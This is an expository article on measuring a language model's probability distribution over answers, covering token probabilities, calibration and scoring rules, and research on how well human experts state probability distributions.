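# Eliciting a language model's full distribution over answers

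## What an answer distribution is and how it is scored

A language model is a program that takes a text and computes a probability for every short piece of text that could come next. A chatbot builds its reply by choosing one piece, adding it to the text and repeating the computation until the reply is complete. The user sees one answer, although the model also gave some probability to others. Those other answers can be useful to a doctor who asks for a diagnosis and wants to know what else the illness could be, or to someone who checks a model's work and wants to know how close it came to a different conclusion.

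An answer distribution is the set of probabilities that a model gives to the possible answers to a question, as measured by a stated method. The most probable answer is the top answer, the one a user normally sees. The remaining answers, ranked by probability, are the alternatives. A distribution is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the answers are right, so that answers given a 30% probability are right 30% of the time. It is more informative the further it is from giving every answer the same probability. Statisticians developed measures of both properties for weather forecasters and other human experts, and most of these measures also apply to language models.

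The words "by some stated method of measurement" are necessary in the definition because different methods give different distributions for the same model and question.

### From token probabilities to an answer

*Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example question "What is an over-the-counter drug I can take for a headache?" A model handles text as tokens, which are short words or parts of longer ones. After the model processes the question, its last stage, the output layer, gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Suppose, with invented figures, that the answer is a single token and the probabilities are 0.40 for "ibuprofen", 0.25 for "paracetamol", 0.25 for "acetaminophen" and 0.10 for "aspirin".

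A decoding rule turns these probabilities into text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so it prints "ibuprofen" each time. Sampling picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so "aspirin" appears in about one reply in ten. A setting called temperature changes the probabilities used for sampling. Values below 1 make the most probable token more likely, and values above 1 make the probabilities more even.

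Paracetamol and acetaminophen, however, are two names for one drug. Their probabilities add up to 0.50, which makes that drug the top answer, so greedy decoding has printed the runner-up. The same thing can happen when two tokens for one option differ only by a leading space. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) describes an option with two token variants at 0.25 each, which together outweigh another option's single variant at 0.40, even though greedy generation would emit the latter. Measuring an answer distribution therefore requires first deciding which strings count as the same answer. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, make the more general point that token probabilities express uncertainty over ways of wording a claim, whereas a reader wants uncertainty over the claim itself. Adding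 up the probabilities of paraphrases works for the name of a drug, but a complex claim has too many paraphrases to list.

Most answers take several tokens, and the probability of the whole is then a product. In the notation of Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, the probability of answer a to question q is

P(a | q) = P(a₁ | q) × P(a₂ | q, a₁) × P(a₃ | q, a₁, a₂) × …

If "ibuprofen" took three tokens with probabilities 0.40, 0.98 and 0.99, the word's probability would be their product, 0.388. Long answers get low probabilities simply because more factors are multiplied, so researchers sometimes use the geometric mean per token instead. A short answer may also be the beginning of a longer one. The depression study had models give a total score from 0 to 24. Its intended rule multiplies the probability of "1" by the probability that no further digit follows, so that a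 model on its way to writing "12" is not counted as having answered "1". Greedy decoding can also miss the most probable answer when answers span several tokens, because it picks the most probable token at each step.

Reporting only the top answer discards its probability and all the other answers. A user who reads "ibuprofen" cannot tell whether its probability was 0.40 or 0.95, and a user who must avoid ibuprofen does not learn what came next. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) treats a model's response to a multiple-choice question as a degree of preference for every option, which examiners discard when they mark the response only as right or wrong. The loss is most serious in safety-critical uses, where the right action can depend on the probabilities of less likely outcomes with severe consequences, as Lane (2025) notes in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration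 metrics*.

### Three things called the model's distribution

Writers use "the model's distribution" to mean any of three quantities. The generation distribution is how often the model would give each answer if asked the question many times. Internal support is how strongly the model's internal state, the numbers it computes while producing an output, favours each answer as correct. The stated distribution is the set of probabilities the model writes when asked for them.

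Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, explain why a model's generation distribution need not match its credences. They define a credence as the probability that a given answer is correct according to one coherent set of beliefs. A credence expresses uncertainty about the world, whereas the variation between sampled replies comes from the random draw in decoding. Treating the frequency of repeated answers as confidence therefore assumes that the two distributions coincide at the temperature in use, which Matta and colleagues call sampling faithfulness. They observe that work based on resampling usually leaves this assumption unstated. They also do not assume that a model has any coherent credence, and use the concept as a standard to compare behaviour against.

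Gekhman and colleagues tested the gap between the answers a model supports internally and the answers it generates. They asked three open models of seven to nine billion parameters about 1,700 factual questions and drew 1,000 answers to each. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal numbers for a question and an answer and predicts whether the answer is correct. The probe ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably than any score built from token probabilities. Its relative advantage averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong, so the researchers added the right answer by hand. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked that answer above every wrong candidate although the model had never produced it, so counting the sampled answers would have missed it. Because the probe is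 itself trained, this result shows that the information is present in the model's internal state, but not that the model uses it.

The stated distribution can differ just as sharply from the generation distribution. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. It answered A in all 200 calls. When they asked it to describe the distribution, it wrote 0.70 and 0.30. *Sample What You Say* (2026) found the same mismatch on five families of distributions. The model stated the family and its parameters correctly for 90% to 100% of targets, but its samples had a median excess total variation distance of 0.37 to 0.82 from the target. Total variation distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no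 overlap. The error was in the output probabilities themselves, so a different decoding rule could correct only part of it.

These experiments are less damning than they look, because the prompt supplied the distribution and the model could describe it by nearly repeating the prompt. Survey data are a harder test. On 100 opinion questions, Jang and colleagues found that asking a model once for the population's distribution of answers came within 0.22 of the real survey results in total variation distance, while pooling its replies as 100 different respondents came within 0.46. *BehaviorBench* (2026) reports that stated distributions also tend to be more accurate than simulated ones on its behavioural science tasks, though there are exceptions. Centaur-70B, a model built to predict human behaviour, ranked second on simulated distributions and last on stated ones. But survey distributions describe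 how other people answer, so predicting them well is only weak evidence that a model can report its own uncertainty about a fact.

A model's stated confidences on factual questions can be badly incoherent. Matta and colleagues had a Qwen reasoning model answer each of 1,500 questions sixteen times and then state its confidence in each answer. When only one answer to a question can be right, the confidences in the distinct answers should sum to one. They missed that total by 5.055 on average, so the distinct answers together received roughly six times the available probability.

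Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, report more hopeful results. They treat a model's belief about a yes-or-no event as a single hidden number and infer it from the outputs to 16 prompts, which ask for probabilities, ratings, decisions and bets. They use 500 cases in each of three domains: kidney disease screening, the results of social science experiments, and Werewolf, a game of hidden roles. For the most capable models, predictions of held-out outputs from this number ordered 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly, and the probabilities that the models wrote out were relatively good measures of it. Results were much worse for weaker models. This suggests that the three quantities become closer as models improve, at least for yes-or-no events, but leaves open whether the same holds for the order of four or five rival answers. Smolin and Wilder also found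 that the inferred belief shifts while a model reasons, so a distribution may describe one run of the model more than the model in general.

### Why probability spreads over several answers

Once the method is settled, the probability may still be spread over several answers for three common reasons, which call for different responses. The model may not have learned the answer, which would explain any spread on a question with one right answer, such as what the active ingredient in Tylenol is. The question may be ambiguous, as when someone asks for the right dose without naming the drug or the patient's age. Or several answers may be correct, as when someone asks for an over-the-counter drug for a headache.

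One patient can present more than one of these at once. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient with fever and pain in the lower right abdomen. The clinician suspects appendicitis or a kidney stone but lacks the information to decide between them, so a higher probability for one diagnosis means a lower probability for the other. The clinician may then order a blood count and a urinalysis, and both tests are appropriate. A clinician who lists both diagnoses is unsure which is correct, but may have no doubt that both tests should be ordered.

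Counting answers alone cannot distinguish a model that is unsure from one that knows several correct answers. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with two headache questions on which 18 of 20 sampled replies are right. When the question is about the ingredient in Tylenol, all 18 correct replies name acetaminophen, so the agreement rate gives a confidence of 0.9. When it is about an over-the-counter drug, six replies name acetaminophen and twelve name ibuprofen, so acetaminophen gets a confidence of only 0.3, although the model is right just as often. LLaMA-3.1-70B shows the same pattern in practice. On questions with one correct answer, its accuracy was 48.0% and its agreement-based confidence averaged 51.3%. On questions with six correct answers, its accuracy rose to 61.7% but its average confidence fell to 35.9%.

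In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) compared all three sources of uncertainty by writing 539 sets of related questions, with one version for each source. If N answers are equally valid and a model spreads its probability over them evenly, each receives 1/N, and the usual measure of uncertainty equals log N. A model with perfect knowledge, asked to name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War, could therefore have the same measured uncertainty as a model that splits its probability between a right answer and a wrong one. Measured uncertainty was lower on ambiguous questions than on questions the models got wrong, because the models almost never asked for clarification and consistently answered one reading. All sixteen methods in the comparison became worse at picking out wrong answers when the test included questions with several valid answers.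 On a scale where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is a random one, the best method for single-answer questions dropped from 0.644 to 0.392, and stated confidence dropped from 0.611 to 0.262.

Clarifying a question and measuring the model's uncertainty again can separate ambiguity from ignorance to some degree. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) finds that uncertainty falls most when ambiguity caused it and least when the model lacked knowledge. Asking the model why it is uncertain works less well. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (2025) finds that models tend to attribute their uncertainty to an ambiguous question and seldom to their own lack of ability.

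The source of the spread also determines what the probabilities should sum to. A generation distribution always sums to one, because each reply counts as one answer. Probabilities of being correct sum to one only when exactly one answer can be right and the list includes a residual, the probability left for "something not on the list". When several answers are correct, the probabilities can validly sum to more than one. A 0.3 beside "ibuprofen" might mean that ibuprofen comes up in three replies out of ten, or that there is a 30% chance that ibuprofen is a correct answer, and the two need different scoring.

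### Ways of recovering the alternatives

Five methods recover more of a model's answer distribution than a single reply shows. Reading the output layer means adding up the probabilities of tokens that belong to the same answer. Suppression blocks the top answer's tokens, deletes that option or tells the model to exclude it, then asks the question again. Resampling asks the same question many times and counts the answers. Asking outright has the model write down its probabilities. Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, distinguish three forms of this request: one answer with a confidence, a fixed number of guesses with a probability for each, and a full distribution that sums to one and includes a "None of the above" entry for any remaining probability. Training for several answers changes the model so that one reply lists several candidates with their probabilities.

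Output-layer readings and resampling both estimate the generation distribution. Asking the model outright yields a stated distribution, as does training it to give several answers with confidences. Suppression yields something slightly different from both because it shows how the model answers a changed question, and the order of those answers may not match the model's original ranking of the alternatives. None of these five methods measures internal support, which requires a probe and access to the model's internal numbers.

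### Calibration and scoring rules

Calibration is measured over many questions, since a single answer is either right or wrong. Lane reviews 82 measures and distinguishes three strengths of calibration. Calibration of the top answer requires, for example, that top answers given 70% are right 70% of the time. Class-wise calibration requires the same of each option's probabilities separately. Full calibration requires that, among all questions on which a model reports the same complete list of probabilities, each option is right as often as its listed probability. Calibration of the top answer is by far the most common test.

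A model can pass a test of confidence calibration even when its confidence is wrong for each answer it names. Suppose a diagnostic program names each of two diseases equally often, always with a confidence of 0.6. If it is right 90% of the time when it names the first disease and 30% of the time when it names the second, it is right 60% of the time overall and passes, even though 0.6 is too low for the first disease and too high for the second. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) therefore proposes a stricter test that checks accuracy separately for each answer the program names.

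The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The analyst sorts answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 0.9 confidence, of which 48 are right, and 40 answers at 0.5, of which 20 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1 and 0, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. Binning makes the figure somewhat arbitrary, because a tiny change in one confidence can move an answer into the next bin. A larger weakness is that a model can score perfectly without helping anyone tell good answers from bad. Matta and colleagues point out that a model which gives its overall accuracy, say 0.7, as its confidence in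 every answer has a calibration error of exactly zero.

Proper scoring rules address that problem by grading each report against the true outcome. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the distribution she believes, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. Two strictly proper rules are in general use.

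The Brier score over all options is the sum of the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others. It runs from 0 for certainty in the right answer to 2 for certainty in a wrong one. Lane's formula also divides by the number of options, so scores from different papers may differ by a constant factor. Language model researchers often use a narrower version, as Lin and colleagues did with GPT-3. It squares the difference between the confidence in the top answer and that answer's correctness, and does not use the probabilities of the other answers.

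The log score, or log loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The penalty is 0.51 nats if the correct answer was given a probability of 0.6, 2.30 nats if it was given 0.1, and infinite if it was given zero. This heavy penalty for excluding the correct answer is useful if the alternatives are of interest. Lane warns that it also lets a few questions with a wrong answer key dominate the total.

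Lane describes how a strictly proper score splits into reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability is the penalty for miscalibration. Resolution is the credit for telling questions and options apart, which means giving reports that go with outcomes different from the average. Uncertainty depends only on the questions, so it is the same for everyone who answers them.

Two further measures take into account more than the top answer. One is second-choice accuracy, which is how often the second answer is right when the first is wrong. It can be compared with two benchmarks. The first is the success rate of a random pick from the remaining options, which is 1/(K − 1) when exactly one of K options is right. The second is the success rate implied by the reported probabilities, which is q₂/(1 − q₁) when the first answer is given probability q₁ and the second q₂.

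A model's answer sets are calibrated if they contain a correct answer as often as their confidence implies. Puri and colleagues measure this with what they call Set ECE, counting a set as correct if at least one of its answers is correct. If only one answer can be correct, the confidence in the set is the sum of the separate confidences. If several can be correct, it is one minus the product of the chances that each is wrong. For a patient who was feverish and coughing blood, one of their models gave 0.40 for tuberculosis, 0.30 for pneumonia and 0.30 for bronchitis. If only one diagnosis could be correct, the set's confidence would be 1.0, leaving no residual probability for other diagnoses. If several could be correct, it would be 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.71. The product rule assumes that the diagnoses are independent, which is doubtful when symptoms share a cause.

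### Two reporters with the same top answer

Most of these measures depend little on the alternatives, as a small example shows. Suppose a long series of questions has four options each. On every question, one option is right with frequency 0.6, another with frequency 0.2, and the other two with frequency 0.1 each. Their positions vary at random from question to question. Reporter A states these frequencies exactly. Reporter B states 0.6 for the leading option and splits the remaining 0.4 evenly, because B doesn't know which of the other three is most likely. Reporter C is overconfident and states 0.67 for the leading option, but splits the remaining 0.33 among the alternatives in the right proportions.

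| Reporter | Stated probabilities | ECE, top answer | Expected Brier score | Expected log loss (nats) | Second-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0 | 0.580 | 1.089 | 1/2 |
| B | 0.6, 0.133, 0.133, 0.133 | 0 | 0.587 | 1.112 | 1/3 |
| C | 0.67, 0.165, 0.0825, 0.0825 | 0.07 | 0.587 | 1.100 | 1/2 |

A reporter who states the true frequencies has an expected Brier score of one minus the sum of the squared frequencies, which for A is 1 − (0.36 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 0.580. Any other report adds the squared distance between the stated and true frequencies, which for B is 0.067² + 0.033² + 0.033², or about 0.007. Second-choice accuracy is measured on the 40% of cases where the leading option is wrong. A's second choice is right in half of these cases (0.2 out of 0.4). B does not rank the remaining three options, so its second choice is a random pick among them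 and is right in a third of these cases.

Calibration does not distinguish A from B. Both give their top answer 60% and are right 60% of the time, and the Brier score for that answer alone is 0.24 for each. B also passes the stricter tests. The options to which B gives 13.3% are right 13.3% of the time, because B cannot rank them and gives them equal probability. Both are also calibrated on the set of their first two answers. A gives this set 80% and is right 80% of the time, while B gives it 73.3% and is right 73.3% of the time.

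The full Brier score and the log loss do rate A better than B, as strictly proper rules must, but only slightly. An even spread over the four options would have an expected Brier score of 0.750. A improves on that by 0.170 and B by 0.163, so B achieves 96% of A's improvement with no information about the order of the alternatives. The log loss is a little more sensitive, and there B achieves 92%. Reporter C's modest overconfidence in the top answer raises the Brier score as much as B's loss of that order does. Both score 0.587, so the score alone can't show which fault a model has. A method that reduces overconfidence could even improve the score while scrambling everything below the top answer.

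So the alternatives need to be tested on the questions where the first answer was wrong. This takes a lot of data. A model that is right 95% of the time gets only 50 of 1,000 questions wrong, which leaves a standard error of about seven percentage points on second-choice accuracy. That is just enough to tell A's one half from B's one third, but too imprecise for finer comparisons. The questions the model gets wrong are also harder than average, so the fair benchmark for a second choice is the success rate that the report implied on those same questions, not its average over the whole test.

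## How well experts' stated distributions hold up

Researchers have checked many thousands of people's stated probabilities against the truth. The results are a useful comparison for a language model's answer distribution because they show what errors to expect when a knowledgeable person states a distribution, and how much a better question can reduce those errors.

Expert elicitation is the formal practice of turning specialists' knowledge into probability distributions. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (O'Hagan, 2019) describes how a facilitator who knows the method questions several experts and combines their answers into one distribution, either with a formula or by having the group agree on one. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (Morgan, 2014) recommends the practice only when the best available research is not enough for a timely decision.

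For an event with a few possible outcomes, the expert gives a probability for each outcome. For a quantity, she usually gives three percentiles. She thinks the true value has a 5% chance of falling below her 5th percentile, a 50% chance of falling below her 50th (the median), and a 5% chance of exceeding her 95th. The range from the 5th to the 95th is her 90% interval.

### Scoring experts on seed questions

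Roger Cooke developed the best-known scoring method, the Classical Model, in the late 1980s. Nuclear regulators, the World Health Organization and the scientists who monitored the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat have used it. The method scores experts on seed questions from their own field, whose answers the facilitator knows or will soon learn. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example from a panel on food-borne illness. US inspectors tested 11,277 samples of raw ground beef for salmonella in 2016, and 48 experts had to estimate how many tested positive.

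The model scores each expert on two properties. Statistical accuracy is a form of calibration. Three percentiles divide the possible values into four bands, which should catch 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. The analyst finds the share s of true values that fell into each band, compares it with the expected share p, and computes

2N × Σ s × ln(s ÷ p)

where N is the number of seed questions. The score is the probability that an expert with correct percentiles would get a figure at least this large by bad luck, which the analyst reads from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score below 0.05 means that the data reject the expert at the 5% level, just as they would reject a scientific hypothesis.

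This test is lenient when there are few seed questions. Suppose an expert answers ten, and two true values fall below her 5th percentile, two above her 95th and three in each of the two middle bands. Her 90% intervals missed four times out of ten, yet her score is about 0.10 and she passes. With a fifth miss, her score drops to about 0.014 and she fails.

The model measures the other property, informativeness, against an even spread over the plausible range. Halving the width of an expert's 90% interval roughly doubles her informativeness. The model multiplies the two scores and weights each expert by the product when it pools their distributions, so an expert can't get a large weight by giving intervals so wide that they always contain the truth.

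### Results from 49 panels

Cooke and his co-authors collected every study of this kind since 2006, which gave them 49 panels with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. About 400 of the experts, or three quarters, failed the accuracy test at the 5% level. If all of them had been well calibrated, about 27 would have failed by chance. These were specialists answering questions in their own fields, in well-resourced studies, and they knew that someone would check their answers.

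The same data also strongly support asking experts for distributions. Cooke and colleagues compared the median of the pooled distribution with the average of the experts' medians, since averaging best guesses is a common way to get a single estimate from a panel. The average's typical error was 1.46 times that of the pooled median when experts were weighted equally, and 1.65 times when they were weighted by performance. Using the pooled median therefore reduced the error by about 32% and 39%, a large gain from information that most surveys of experts never collect.

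On the ground-beef question, the true number of positive samples was 200. The experts' medians averaged 533, while the medians of both pooled distributions were close to 200. Averaging medians weights every guess equally, however unsure the expert was. Pooling averages the probabilities instead, so an expert who spreads her probability over a wide range has little influence at any one point. Averaging percentiles can also produce a badly overconfident interval. If one expert's 90% interval runs from 0 to 1 and another's from 10 to 11, averaging the ends gives 5 to 6, which both experts think very unlikely, whereas pooling keeps probability on both original ranges.

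The 65% figure warrants more caution than the 46% because the performance weights were set on the same seed questions used to measure the improvement. A separate test avoided this by setting the weights on 80% of each panel's seed questions and scoring the pooled distribution on the rest. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 42 of the 49 panels because its distributions were narrower. Its statistical accuracy was slightly worse, with an average score of 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weighting, where a perfectly accurate assessor would average 0.5.

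Weighting experts makes sense only if the differences between them are real. The researchers tested this by randomly shuffling the answers to each seed question among a panel's members, 1,000 times per panel. If the differences were due to luck, the original panel's average accuracy should have exceeded the 95th percentile of its shuffled versions in two or three panels, but it did so in 20. Some experts are therefore consistently better than others at judging their own uncertainty, although the researchers estimate that chance could explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels. Neither test can establish that skill on the seed questions carries over to the questions the panel was convened to answer, though this is more plausible the more closely the seed questions resemble the real ones.

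### Intervals that are too narrow

When stated distributions fail, they are usually too narrow. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) reviewed experiments in which people gave intervals that should have missed the truth 2% of the time but missed it 20% to 50% of the time. In later work, 90% intervals contained the truth only 30% to 60% of the time, according to *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008).

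Experts give better best guesses and tighter ranges than novices, but their stated 90% intervals are no more reliable. McKenzie and his colleagues asked 92 students at the University of California, San Diego and 43 information technology professionals for 90% intervals on 40 questions, half about the university and half about the technology industry, so each group was expert on one half and novice on the other. Experts' intervals were better centred on the truth but also narrower, and these two effects on the hit rate cancelled out, leaving experts about as overconfident as novices. In a second experiment, both groups wrongly predicted that the experts would be much less overconfident.

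One objection to this research is that experimenters may pick questions with surprising answers, which would make sensible people look overconfident. O'Hagan raises this possibility for questions about quantities such as populations and river lengths. Such selection can't explain the results of a 1973 experiment by Brown that Lichtenstein and colleagues describe. Brown asked 31 people to forecast 14 quantities, such as the consumer price index, and gave them historical data for each. For 11 of the questions, 98% intervals running from the historical minimum to the historical maximum would all have contained the true value. The participants' own 98% intervals missed 42% of the time.

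### Anchoring on the best guess

The usual explanation for narrow intervals is anchoring, which Tversky and Kahneman described in 1974. People estimate a number by starting from one already in mind and adjusting it, usually too little. When asked for a 5th and a 95th percentile, they start from the most likely value and adjust too little in both directions, which makes the interval too narrow.

The anchor can also come from the question. O'Hagan told people on his training courses that 18.8 million people in England and Wales had given a census answer other than "Christian". He then asked how probable it was that more than 8 million of them were Muslim, and how probable it was that more than 2 million were. About 90 participants answered the questions in each order. Those who were asked about 8 million first gave higher probabilities, on average, for both questions. The participants weren't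 a random sample of any population, but the effect appeared across all ten courses, with a single reversal.

Another of O'Hagan's exercises suggests that part of the problem is how people interpret percentages. Participants imagined driving a customer to Heathrow and gave an upper limit for the journey time. Some were asked for a limit they were 95% confident the journey would not exceed, and others for one they were "almost sure" it would not exceed. Both groups answered about 90 minutes on average. They seem to have given a time they thought very likely to be enough, regardless of the wording. This was one small sample, but if the result is general, asking for a 99% interval instead of a 95% one would not reliably produce a wider range.

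### Causes missing from the list

Overly narrow intervals are a problem when experts estimate quantities. When the answer is one of several distinct possibilities, as in a medical diagnosis, it matters more that people give too little probability to possibilities that aren't listed. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed this in 1978 with a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the design and figures again.

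The participants considered 100 occasions on which a car failed to start and estimated how many were due to each cause. One group of students saw a tree with six named causes and a branch for "all other problems". Two other groups each saw a tree with three of the named causes removed, and were warned that the named categories probably did not cover everything. The researchers then repeated part of the experiment with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. The table gives the mean number of failures out of 100 that each group attributed to each cause.

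| Cause | Students, full tree (93 people) | Students, short tree A (29) | Students, short tree B (26) | Mechanics, full tree (13) | Mechanics, short tree A (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | removed | 41.0 | 48.3 |
| Starting system | 19.5 | removed | 35.7 | 10.8 | removed |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | removed | 9.6 | 22.9 |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | removed | 34.3 | 24.8 | removed |
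| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | removed | 5.1 | 7.3 |
| Mischief | 5.1 | removed | 7.3 | 2.5 | removed |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 | 6.0 | 21.5 |
| What "all other" should have been | | 46.8 | 61.1 | | 44.1 |

Students who saw tree A should have moved the 39 failures that belonged to the missing branches into "all other problems", but they moved about six. Their answers nearly match the full-tree figures for the four remaining branches scaled up to total 100, as if the missing causes did not exist. The scaled figures are 43 for the battery, 32 for fuel, 12 for the engine and 13 for everything else.

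The mechanics moved about 41% of the missing probability into the residual, compared with 16% for students who saw the same tree. Slovic and colleagues conclude that the mechanics were almost as insensitive as the students, though by these figures they did a little better than that. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a comparison of experts and laymen, likewise found that people who know more about the subject are less biased by missing branches but still don't correct for them fully. Expertise seems to help more with missing branches than with intervals, but even the mechanics gave the residual less than half the probability it should have had.

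Psychologists have disagreed about why this happens. The missing causes may not come to mind, people may be unsure which faults belong under which heading, or they may reasonably assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important. Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested these three explanations against each other in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*. O'Hagan suggests a fourth, that people tend to spread probability evenly over whatever categories they see. Even spreading can't fully explain the effect, because in a follow-up experiment people who saw a shortened tree also judged it less likely that the car would fail to start, and that judgement doesn't involve dividing a fixed total among categories.

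### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, turned findings like these into a general account of how people judge probability. Its central claim is that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of one event can get different probabilities. Each description A has a support s(A), which is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

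P(A, B) = s(A) ÷ [s(A) + s(B)]

If A is the same event as "A₁ or A₂", where A₁ and A₂ can't both happen, the theory adds that

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Splitting a description into its parts tends to raise its support and the total probability people give the event. Suppose a fault has four possible causes, one of them the battery, and a person gives each a support of 1 when she considers it alone. If she compares the battery with "something else", she may give that phrase a support of only 1.5, half the total of 3 that the other causes would get separately. The battery's probability is its share of the total support, 1 ÷ 2.5, or 0.40. If the question lists the other three causes and she gives each its full support, the battery's probability drops to 1 ÷ 4, or 0.25. If she instead judges each of the four causes in turn against "something else", each gets 0.40 and the total is 1.6.

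Totals above one are common in practice. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, told 115 Stanford students and staff about college students who were each majoring in one of four social sciences. The participants judged the probability of each major separately, given one course the student had taken. Only seven gave probabilities that added up to one or less. The reasoning model described earlier had the same problem in an extreme form, with confidences in rival answers that added up to about six.

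The excess was also larger when the evidence was a course typical of social science students, such as statistics, than when it was an untypical one, such as French literature. Statistics fits all four majors, so it made each look more likely when judged alone, although it gave little reason to prefer any one of them. Koehler and colleagues explain this by proposing that people discount the residual (all the other options) more heavily when the option they are judging has more support. Someone with a strong case for psychology spends less effort thinking through what "not psychology" would include. This is a problem for listing alternatives, because the residual gets the least attention when several answers look plausible.

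*Probability Judgment in Medicine*, by Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, found that physicians make the same mistake when given brief case descriptions. However, splitting a category into atypical examples can lower its judged probability instead of raising it. *From Confidence to Spillover Effects* (2026) still describes the effect as robust, after finding that people estimated higher carbon emissions when a description listed the components separately.

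A facilitator can reduce this neglect by listing the alternatives before asking for any probabilities, and by describing them all in equal detail, since splitting only one of them would inflate its share. The list still needs a catch-all category for causes nobody has thought of, and the fault-tree results suggest that experts will usually give it too low a probability.

### Fixed bins and self-made intervals

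Because of anchoring, distributions may come out wider if the facilitator chooses the values and asks the expert for probabilities, instead of choosing the probabilities and asking for values. When asked for a 95th percentile, an expert starts from her best guess and stays too close to it. She doesn't need to start from a best guess to say how likely it is that Canada has more than 25 million people. If she starts from a probability of 50% and adjusts too little, her answers will be too cautious rather than overconfident. Values chosen by the facilitator also stay fixed when her best guess is wrong, whereas an interval she sets herself moves with that guess.

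In a 1975 experiment described in Lichtenstein's review, Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards asked groups of seven to nine students about 20 quantities. Some students gave probabilities or odds for fixed values, and others named percentiles. The true values fell in the extreme tails of the distributions clearly less often when students gave probabilities or odds. Pitz similarly found that 44 students were better calibrated when they gave probabilities for fixed-width intervals.

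Weather forecasters showed the reverse in two experiments by Murphy and Winkler. Five forecasters who set their own intervals for the next day's high temperature were better calibrated than four who gave probabilities for fixed-width intervals of 5 and 9 degrees Fahrenheit. This may be chance, since only nine people took part. Another possible reason is that the fixed-width intervals were centred on each forecaster's own median, so they moved with the best guess, as self-set intervals do.

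Fixed bins also introduce a bias, because people tend to spread probability evenly over the categories they are given. O'Hagan asked course participants how many medals China would win at the next summer Olympics. The lowest category, "less than 60", received an average probability of 0.077, but when he split it in two, the two parts received a total of 0.104. Spreading probability evenly makes a distribution wider, which counteracts overconfidence. Part of the better calibration that bins produce may therefore come from this bias, and the result will depend on the number and placement of the bins. The bias matters little for the overall width of a distribution but much more for the order of its less likely options, because it flattens the differences between them.

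Two question formats from 2010 put these ideas into practice. Haran, Moore and Morewedge divided the whole range of possible values into bins, had people give every bin a probability, and computed the interval from the answers. Because the bins cover the full range, the respondent has to consider values far from her best guess. Speirs-Bridge and colleagues used four steps, asking the expert for the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and then her confidence that the truth lies in her range. The analyst can then widen or narrow the range to a standard level of confidence. The expert never has to produce a range for a percentage that someone else chose, which avoids the problem that O'Hagan's taxi exercise exposed. Both teams reported less overconfidence than with ordinary interval questions, though neither format eliminated it.

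### Practice and feedback

The best-calibrated people in this literature are weather forecasters. The United States Weather Bureau collected rain forecasts from across the country in 1967 and 1968. The stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 0.03 for the period immediately after the forecast and 0.05 for the most distant period. Forecasters in some earlier studies had overestimated the probability of rain, and Murphy credited the improvement largely to their growing experience with probabilities. Forecasters make similar forecasts every day and soon learn whether it rained. Expert bridge players have the same advantage because they learn within minutes whether a contract succeeded, and Keren found in 1987 that they were also well calibrated.

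Training can improve calibration in the laboratory. In a 1958 experiment by Adams and Adams, people judged whether pairs of words were synonyms, antonyms or unrelated, and saw their own calibration curves after each of five sessions. Their average calibration error fell by 48%, while the average error of six people without this feedback rose by 36%. Oskamp used two kinds of training to improve the calibration of psychology students who were classifying patients from personality tests. Students who received feedback on their calibration lowered their average confidence from 78% to 74%, while their accuracy stayed at 68%. Students who learned better rules for the task raised their accuracy from 67% to 73%, while their confidence stayed at 78%.

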